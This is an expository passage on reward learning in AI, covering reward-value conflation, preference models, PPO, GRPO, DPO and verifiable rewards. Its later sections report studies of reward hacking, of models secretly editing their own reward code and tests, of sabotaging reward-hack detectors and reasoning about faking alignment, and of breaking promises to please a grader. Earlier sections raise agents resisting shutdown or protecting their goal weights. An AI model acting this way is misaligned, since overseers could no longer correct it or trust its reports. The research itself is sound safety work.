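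An instant change in the dopamine response doesn't settle whether dopamine makes cues attractive directly or only teaches the brain what to value. In 2024, Robke and colleagues wrote that researchers were actively debating how readily dopamine signals adapt and by which kind of learning. They concluded that both model-based and model-free mechanisms contribute. The case for separate evaluators doesn't depend on the outcome of that debate, because the rats' behaviour changed whichever role dopamine played.

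### Byrnes's two-layer design

Some writers on AI safety see the brain as a source of designs. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* predicts that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from research on how the brain's mostly hardwired "steering" system sets goals for the part that learns. In Byrnes's explanation of the salt result, for example, when an animal that is short of salt thinks about eating a salty cracker, a learned predictor signals that a salty taste is coming. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem detect the shortage and reward the thought. The animal doesn't need to have enjoyed salt before, because the rule that rewards thoughts of salt during a shortage is innate.

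*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an AI version of this, in which learned assessments feed into a simple, adjustable desirability function. Besides allowing quick control, the design lets people read that function and see which effects made a plan attractive, even if the assessments themselves are complicated. Byrnes also expects an AI to need many rewards per second, far more than people could provide. Rewards that combine learned assessments with some direct measurements are a compromise between rare human feedback and an entirely learned reward model.

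An agent that is rewarded for its thoughts could collect reward just by daydreaming about salt. After commenters pointed out a flaw in the 2020 essay, Byrnes changed the proposal so that reward depends on the change in expectation. The agent gains reward when it starts to expect salt and loses reward if it drops the plan. Byrnes has since marked the essay as out of date, but the problem applies to any agent that gets reward for what it imagines.

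*Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* develops the same idea for value functions. The agent learns a separate value for each component of the reward and adds them up when it makes a choice. Suppose 7 of the 10 points at the end of the chain from A through B to C come from a user's approval and 3 come from finishing the task. At A, the agent stores 5.67 for approval and 2.43 for the task, which add up to 8.1. If the designers decide that rewarding approval was a mistake, they can set its weight to zero. The value of the chain immediately falls to 2.43, and the agent takes the side door if the 5 points there are for finishing the task. An agent with a single stored value needed five more walks to make the same change.

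Byrnes expects only a few percent more computation, because the agent needs more outputs from its value network but not more networks. The policy would still produce habitual actions for a while, but the agent would reject them after evaluating them. A commenter objects that an agent that plans ahead can already respond immediately. That is true if it imagines every step up to the reward, but most of the planners described earlier rely on a value function after a few steps.

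The method works only for changes that the designers prepared for. If finishing the task became worth less for some other reason, the stored 2.43 would be out of date like any other learned value. The rats' brains had the same limitation, since evolution had prepared them for a shortage of salt. The stored values are also based on the agent's old policy, so they may be inaccurate for what it would do under the new weights.

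The time horizon is a more serious difficulty for the comparison with brains. Byrnes wants supervisors to be able to redirect an AI instantly, even when it is making complex plans about the distant future. But in Byrnes's account of the rat experiments, instant revaluation works mainly for rewards seconds away. Separate value functions could predict each component of reward further ahead, but the design would then no longer closely follow the mechanism that explains the rats' behavior. There is also no working system to test the design on, since *Reward Function Design* describes brain-like artificial general intelligence as a "yet-to-be-invented" variation on actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning.

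### A weight that learning doesn't correct

Adjustable weights also let an AI fail in a new way that resembles incentive sensitisation. Suppose a software fault multiplies the weight on user approval by 5. The agent would put approval ahead of its task, even if it predicted the approval and the task results perfectly. Testing its value estimates would reveal no error, and training them further wouldn't help.

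Unlike doctors who treat addiction, designers can read the weight and reset it, but they also have to protect it. An attacker or the agent itself could change the agent's priorities by altering a few numbers. An agent with long-term plans might also try to stop its supervisors from resetting the weight, just as Omohundro expects agents to protect their goals. The experiments on rats don't address this risk, because a rat can't plan to preserve its own κ.

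## When a reward model absorbs value and means become ends

Changing the weights on an agent's rewards only helps if its reward model has learned reward. A model trained on people's choices may have absorbed value too, an error that Marklund and colleagues call conflation. An assistant that makes this error about Alice will keep serving her vegetables instead of looking for healthier ice cream.

### How value gets into the reward model

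In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The reward model gives each state a reward, and the total for a clip is its partial return. Training adjusts the rewards on the assumption that the person picks clip 1 with probability

σ(partial return of clip 1 − partial return of clip 2)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

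In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach the corner of a grid. The only reward is in that corner, so any two clips that stop short of it have the same partial return, and the formula predicts that a person is equally likely to pick either one. But a person would probably pick the clip in which the robot gets closer. The reward model can fit that choice only by giving some reward to squares near the corner.

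Marklund and colleagues assume that people choose by the bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the clip plus the value of its last state. Suppose two one-step clips start in state s, and one ends in x and the other in y. The person compares r(s) + V(x) with r(s) + V(y). The r(s) terms cancel, so the choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). The reward model compares r̂(s) + r̂(x) with r̂(s) + r̂(y), so it fits the choices perfectly if r̂(x) − r̂(y) equals V(x) − V(y).

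One of the three theorems generalises this. If all the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link every state to every other, then with unlimited data the reward model learns the value function, apart from a constant. This happens even if the person's value estimates are completely accurate. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

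### The definition and a three-state example

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a mixture of the true reward, r, and the optimal value function, V*:

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

The proxy, r̂, is the reward function the agent actually optimises. The positive constant c and the constant k allow for rescaling or shifting, neither of which affects the ranking of policies here. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the proxy is the value function.

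The paper's example has a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with reward M. The agent can stay or move in the first two states. If it tries to move from the common state, it reaches the intermediate state with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and the goal always leads back to the common state.

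Let ε = 0.01 and M = 20. The intended policy is to keep moving. An agent that follows it spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, so its average reward per step is

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.19/1.02 ≈ 0.19

Suppose the proxy gives +1 at the intermediate state instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. An agent that keeps moving receives about 0.21 per step from the proxy, while one that stays at the intermediate state receives 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 at the intermediate state has the same effect.

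A proxy like this takes very little conflation. With the common state's value set to 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 and the goal has a value of 19.8. A mixture with β = 0.1 gives the intermediate state a proxy reward of about 0.96. The smallest β that makes the agent stay depends on how hard it is to get back to the goal:

| Chance of leaving the common state at each step | Average reward of the intended policy | Conflation needed for the agent to stay |
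|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 63% |

A larger prize also makes the example more sensitive. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 2% conflation is enough. By another theorem, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent will end up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The remaining theorem combines the two results. If the reward model learns from single-step comparisons and the person's values are accurate, the proxy is the value function. With ε = 0.01, the agent then stays at the intermediate state whenever M is above about 1.01, because the proxy rates that state almost as highly as the goal and the agent can remain there indefinitely.

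### When conflation does serious harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive:

- Some states give high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

They expect the problem to occur in more complex environments with both properties, but they prove it only for the three-state example. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict for most real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

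The result also depends on a patient agent, because the theorems use average reward over an endless run to evaluate policies. If the proxy pays +1 at the intermediate state and the discount factor is 0.9, staying there is worth 10 and moving on is worth at least 19, so the agent goes to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 100 and continuing round the cycle is worth about 41, so the agent stays.

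Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist may start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. A reward model trained on people's choices between therapy transcripts might reward these short periods of restraint. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would presumably notice and fix this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

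### Waiting at the top of a ladder

Marklund and colleagues take their main real example from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In that study, agents learned nine Atari games without seeing the score, using an expert player's demonstrations and a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips.

The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. The reward they earned from the model rose while their game scores collapsed.

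In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung and waited there indefinitely. As in the three-state example, the agent could stay on the rung forever but couldn't keep returning to the end of the level. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, without jumping up to catch the suspect.

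The ladder example clearly shows an agent treating a means as an end, but it is weaker evidence about why the reward model made the mistake. The frozen models seem to have learned from labels generated by a program rather than by people. The program rated whichever clip earned more points as better, so its labels didn't reflect any expectation about what would happen next. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the models were exploitable partly because they got the timing of rewards slightly wrong. Some labels also automatically favoured the expert's clips over the agent's early attempts, which could have made places along the expert's route look rewarding.

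The study's experiments with human labellers give more direct evidence. The researchers told the labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the labellers still tried to guide the agent. They preferred clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this created "reward pits" where the agent repeated useless movements. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes found it worthwhile to drop the ball because it could easily hit the next one. In Beamrider, however, agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on the program's labels, probably because the labellers rewarded useful intermediate steps.

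Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. If labelling continued during training, people could mark down a useless behaviour as soon as it became common. The frozen evaluator in the screening experiments protected the agent because it had learned roughly the right reward before the agent encountered the flaw, whereas these Atari reward models already contained the flaw when training began.

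### Avoiding shutdown as an end in itself

The usual argument is that an AI might resist shutdown because survival is a means to its ends, since an agent that is switched off can't achieve most goals. Marklund and colleagues suggest another way this resistance could arise, though it is hypothetical and they don't test it.

Suppose people want an agent to shut down, so steps towards shutdown have high value because of where they lead. If the reward model counts this value as reward, it will reward the steps themselves. The agent can shut down only once, but it may be able to repeat the steps or remain just short of finishing, so it could get more reward by staying on.

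If this happened, giving the agent the goal of shutting down wouldn't solve the problem, even though an agent with that goal has no ordinary reason to survive. For this to happen, the agent would have to plan far enough ahead to prefer many small rewards to the single reward for shutting down, and the people training it would have to miss the delay.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

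Designers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the goal may take a long time to find it. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received reward for getting closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting reward whenever it approached and losing nothing when it moved away.

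In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the agent gains the increase in potential when it moves closer and loses it again when it moves away, so returning to its starting point adds no net reward. This potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

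Even the value function can safely serve as the potential in potential-based shaping. In the three-state example, conflating value with reward gives the agent extra reward for every step it spends at the intermediate state. Potential-based shaping adds reward when the agent arrives there, but staying adds 18.6 − 18.6 = 0, so the agent still loses 1 per step by waiting.

Shaping with the optimal value function turns the reward into the optimal advantage:

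A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. In the three-state example, where it is measured relative to the average reward of 0.19, the proxies compare as follows:

| State and action | True reward | Value used as reward | Advantage used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Common state, move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
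| Intermediate state, stay | −1 | 18.6 | −1.19 |
| Intermediate state, move | −1 | 18.6 | 0 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 0 |

An agent that uses value as reward stays at the intermediate state, while one that uses advantage follows the intended policy.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a possible explanation for why standard reward learning often works well. If people judge how good an agent's decisions are, a reward model that assumes they are judging partial return will learn an approximate advantage function. The researchers prove that using the exact advantage function as reward preserves the optimal policies. It also makes learning easier, because the immediate reward already identifies the best action.

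The reward model's input also affects whether it absorbs value. In single-step comparisons from the same state, either the better decision or the better prospects could explain the person's choice. A model that scores only states can fit that choice only by giving higher reward to the more promising state, while a model that also takes the action as input can instead learn something close to the advantage. The Atari reward models took four video frames as input but not the agent's action, which may have made them more likely to conflate reward with value.

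### Approximate advantages

A learned advantage function is never exact. Adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so the training data can't determine that number. But the number can change what the agent does: adding 0.1 per step may make it go in circles forever, while subtracting 0.1 may make it end the episode as soon as it can.

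Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grids with simulated choices. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two did equally well in all but 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the difference matched a prediction based on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. The agent that used advantage as reward avoided ending the episode if the most rewarding loop had a positive total, and tried to end it if that total was negative.

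Letting clips continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each extra step, gave the reward model a fixed zero point, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it completely.

Marklund and colleagues say these experiments show that agents do poorly with an approximate advantage function. But Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "not ruinous to performance" on average, and in one of their tests agents learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward. They still recommend acting on the advantage directly, and warn that a bias towards ending or continuing an episode is common.

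An advantage function is also limited because it describes the best decisions in a particular environment. If a direct route opened from the common state to the goal, the true reward function would still be correct. The old advantage function would have no score for the new action, because it doesn't record that the other actions are worthwhile as means to the goal.

### Choice models that separate goals from beliefs

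The reward model's mistakes come from a wrong assumption about how people choose, so researchers have tried to replace that assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choose the clip with less regret. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones:

regret = sum over the clip of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

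For example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. In a delivery game on a grid, the regret model predicted people's choices better than partial return did. It also tended to produce better policies.

The regret model's weakness is that it assumes people know which decisions are best. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. This person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumes the person understands the grid will conclude that a large reward is on the left.

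Their alternative is to fit a reward function and a value function together, using the bootstrapped return. In the treasure example, the value function learns that the person expects good results from the left edge, and the reward function can still learn that only the treasure matters.

The data can separate reward from value because reward counts at every step of a clip, while value counts only at the end. In the three-state example, suppose one clip shows the agent waiting at the intermediate state for three steps, and another shows it waiting in the common state and reaching the intermediate state on the third step. Both clips end in the same state, so the value cancels. The total rewards are −3 for the first clip and 0 for the second, so the person should pick the second about 95% of the time. A reward model that had absorbed value would predict a preference for the first.

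Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, any reward and value functions that together explain all of a person's choices between clips will include a correct reward function. The person's beliefs about the environment don't have to be right. But the person must choose between clips based on what they expect to happen after each one, and must expect every clip's effects to fade eventually. The second assumption would fail for a clip that shows permanent damage.

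They also compare what each method would learn from unlimited data if the learner knows how the environment works:

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Correct goals | Can be wrong | Correct goals |
| Regret, with accurate beliefs | Correct goals | Correct goals | Correct goals |
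| Regret, with false beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| Bootstrapped return | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Correct goals |

The bootstrapped model is therefore the safest of the three assumptions, but it doesn't help if people judge decisions by false beliefs.

The method may also need a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 10% of the reward's range. That is more than twice as many labels as Ibarz and colleagues used for a whole Atari game. Marklund and Van Roy deliberately made the test hard by excluding pairs of clips that ended in the same state. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same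 state, and slower when the simulated person's values were larger. The simulated people also followed the bootstrapped model exactly, which real people won't.

*SP3O* (2026) uses a model of human choice that falls between partial return and regret. The model includes a version of the Q-function, so it accounts for what happens after a clip without assuming that people fully understand the environment. SP3O learns from people's choices without training a reward model, so there is none to absorb value. But this also means designers can't inspect or correct the reward separately from the agent's other preferences.

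### Changing how people choose

Another approach is to change how people choose so that their choices fit the learner's assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices towards the displayed measure. This isn't practical for real training, because computing those numbers requires the true reward function. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures had the same effect, with 10 people in each group. When the researchers moved people to a different game, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out. But untrained people in the new game followed the regret model more closely than trained people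 followed partial return.

The simplest method was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly but measurably towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no clear effect on their choices, although it led to better learned reward functions in this game.

Choices that agreed more closely with a preference model didn't always produce a better reward function. People trained to use partial return in the original game followed it more closely than untrained people did, but the reward functions learned from their choices did worse. The researchers attribute this to the fact that partial return can leave several reward functions equally consistent with the data.

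Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test the bootstrapped-return model, and the earlier human data can't distinguish it from the regret model. The earlier game involved no chance, so the two models predict the same choices if both clips start in the same state and people's value estimates are accurate. To separate the models, researchers would need to study people who misunderstand the game, since the bootstrapped model's main advantage is that it allows for false beliefs.

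The researchers also suggest asking people several kinds of questions and learning from all the answers. Comparing outcomes could teach an agent that winning a lottery is better than losing, and comparing decisions could teach it that buying the ticket was a mistake.

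## Reward models, critics and policies in language model training

A language model in training is an agent whose state is the text so far and whose actions are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is the policy. Developers first train it to predict text and imitate good answers, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In that last stage they may run up to four networks at once, but they usually deploy only one.

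### PPO: a reward model and a critic

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is an actor-critic method. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Human labellers ranked several answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to score the preferred ones higher. The policy then wrote new answers, and the reward model scored those. The reward for answer y to prompt x was

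R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, π is the probability of the answer under the policy, and π₀ is its probability under a copy of the policy frozen before this stage. The second term penalises the policy for diverging from the copy.

The reward model scores only the finished answer, so the critic estimates after each token what that score will be. PPO uses these estimates to calculate an advantage for every token and makes tokens with positive advantages more likely. It also limits the size of each change. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, if a token with a positive advantage starts at a probability of 10%, PPO stops pushing it higher in that round of updates once it passes 12%.

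The reward model and the critic are separate networks with separate training signals, but they can start out identical. OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's critic as a copy of its reward model. The reward model then stayed frozen, while the critic learned from the rewards that the policy's answers received.

Scoring whole answers makes reward-value conflation less likely when the conversation ends with the answer, because there is no later reward for the score to include. In a long conversation, a labeller might still prefer a reply because of what it seems to lead to, as with the hypothetical AI therapist.

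After training, the developer can delete the reward model, the critic and the frozen copy, because the policy generates its answers without them. Correcting the reward model at that point therefore doesn't change the policy's answers, just as correcting Dreamer's reward predictor doesn't change what its actor does.

### GRPO: no critic

A critic for a large language model is itself a large network. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without one. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

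A = (r − μ) / σ

μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO still uses a value estimate, because the group's average reward estimates how much reward the policy can expect on that prompt. But the training program recalculates this average each time and then discards it, so there is no trained value function to inspect or reuse.

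GRPO gives rare successes the largest updates. If only one answer in 16 earns the reward, its advantage is 3.87, whether it solved the problem or exploited a bug in the scoring. Basic GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer includes a remark about what the grader probably checks, and then succeeds for unrelated reasons, GRPO makes the remark more likely too. A good critic could give the remark no credit, since it didn't change the expected result.

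### DPO: no separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on pairs of answers without first training a reward model. It uses the fact that, if a policy is optimal for the penalised reward that PPO uses, the reward can be worked out from the policy's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt

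The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore puts this expression into the usual formula for human choices and adjusts the policy to fit the labels. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as under the frozen copy and the rejected one 20 times less likely. The difference in implied reward is about 0.6, which gives a predicted 65% chance that a person would pick the preferred answer.

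Anyone who keeps both the policy and the frozen copy can calculate this implied reward, but they can't correct it without changing the policy, because the two share the same weights. It also doesn't separate reward from value. In follow-up work in 2024, Rafailov and colleagues analysed the same expression one token at a time. At the optimum, it equals

r + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential, so nobody can tell how much of a token's score is reward and how much is expected future reward.

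### Rewards from automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, a program can often score an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. Developers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A typical recipe in Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* uses more than 100,000 such problems and 16 to 64 answers to each, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. When DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way in 2025, it avoided learned reward models partly because the policy might hack them.

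The policy can also hack an automatic check. A coding agent, for instance, may be able to edit the test files or find the expected answers. Developers can combine automatic checks with a reward model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a simplified coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score.

The policy can even supply its own reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to rate each of its answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward in GRPO. The 60 training runs produced very different models. In at least one run, the model learned to praise its own draft and give it 10 out of 10. Training rewarded the rating step only for naming a valid number, so the model had no direct incentive to rate itself highly, but answers it rated highly still became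 more common. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows how little protection remains when the same weights write and judge the answers.

| Method | What scores the answers | What estimates the score in advance | What the developer deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with human preferences | A learned reward model | A critic | The policy |
| GRPO | A reward model or a program | The group average | The policy |
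| DPO | The labels on pairs of answers | Nothing | The policy |
| Automatic checks with PPO or GRPO | A program | A critic or the group average | The policy |

With all four methods, the deployed model can act without a reward model or critic, so a developer who wants to use either during deployment has to add it.

### Search at run time

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to make a reward model part of the agent's decision, as it is in MuZero. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Replacing the reward model changes the next answer without any retraining.

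In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to judge solutions to school math problems. Accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more candidate solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. The team attributed the decline to solutions that fooled the verifier.

Reward models that score each step of a solution can pick correct solutions more often than ones that score only the result. In a 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, a step-by-step reward model chose from 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final results and 70% for a majority vote among the answers.

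Developers can also keep PPO's value network, the critic, instead of discarding it after training. In 2023, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues proposed using it to guide a tree search over the next tokens. A critic is better suited to this than a model trained only on finished answers, because it was trained to evaluate partial ones. But it learned to estimate the value of a partial answer as completed by the policy it was trained with, and search changes how the answer continues.

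### Over-optimisation against reward models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a language model optimises harder against a reward model. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored the same answers with the large one. The scores from the small model kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first and then fell.

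They measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL, where KL is the average log ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new policy's answers. The true score followed different curves for the two ways of optimising:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the size of the reward model. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, sampling more answers would make the chosen one worse, even though the reward model would give it a higher score.

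Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true score declined. In the reinforcement learning runs, penalising distance from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't give a better true score at the same distance. These results come from older models and an artificial judge, so the turning points don't transfer directly to current systems.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for DPO and two related methods, often before one full pass through the training data. The policy still overfitted to an implied reward model.

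The form of a score can matter as much as who or what produces it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, and the auditor hacked both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. The reward was harder to hack when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. The best version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also needed practice on models with no hidden behaviour to keep false alarms low.

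### From hacking to tampering

In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, behaviour that models learned in earlier training tasks sometimes generalised to rewriting their own reward function. Those tasks rewarded flattery and then editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the final test, the model could see and edit a mock copy of its own training code. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests in a way that hid the change. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts.

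In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment closer to real training. They took a pretrained model, taught it about possible hacks through extra documents or prompts, and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to such hacks. One hack was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

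The model learned to reward hack, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This comes close to tampering, because a weaker detector would let more hacks through in later training. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

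When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable for the task, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The reward function and the hacks were the same as under the original prompt. So what the model learned to value depended on the context in which it earned the reward, as well as on the reward function.

The models in this experiment started with knowledge of the hacks, and the researchers chose the tasks for their flaws. The experiment therefore shows what hacking can lead to in realistic tasks, but provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

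### Hacking and reward-seeking

Neither experiment settles whether the models were pursuing reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. The boat that collected boosts was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward model. A programming model that decides against faking a test result because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

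*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Graders here include reward models, test programs and deployment monitors. Reward-seeking is difficult to test for because a model that tries to satisfy its grader and one that tries to do what its developer wants behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

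Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python, and users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then wrote code for ordinary tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used the compact style.

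Changing one preference at a time hadn't worked. The models assumed that if one authority liked a style, the others would like it too. Putting two authorities in conflict removes this ambiguity. The size of the effect is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where R₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it, R₂ is how often it uses the same style when the grader prefers the alternative, and logit R = log[R / (1 − R)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

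To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which started out favouring the grader, but the result also shows that a near-zero score is hard to interpret.

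### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This suggests the later models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

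The increase was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on two other sets that the researchers examined closely. Some models may not have recalled the documents while working.

The promise task tested honesty as well as coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

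| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. The main effect of the documents was therefore to make it far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is only partly reassuring, because its honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

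These checkpoints also showed signs of reward-seeking without any added documents. In tests designed to elicit this behavior, they reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one case, the model ignored a user's request for an odd number when a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones.

Training models to hack made them more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that outside researchers had trained to hack, and measured how much their coding style shifted towards the grader's preference. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified model to 86 in the hacking one. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Both shifts grew, but their sizes differ so much that it is risky to generalise from either model.

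*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with automatic checks, and didn't reproduce the result. The models and their training are different, so this doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

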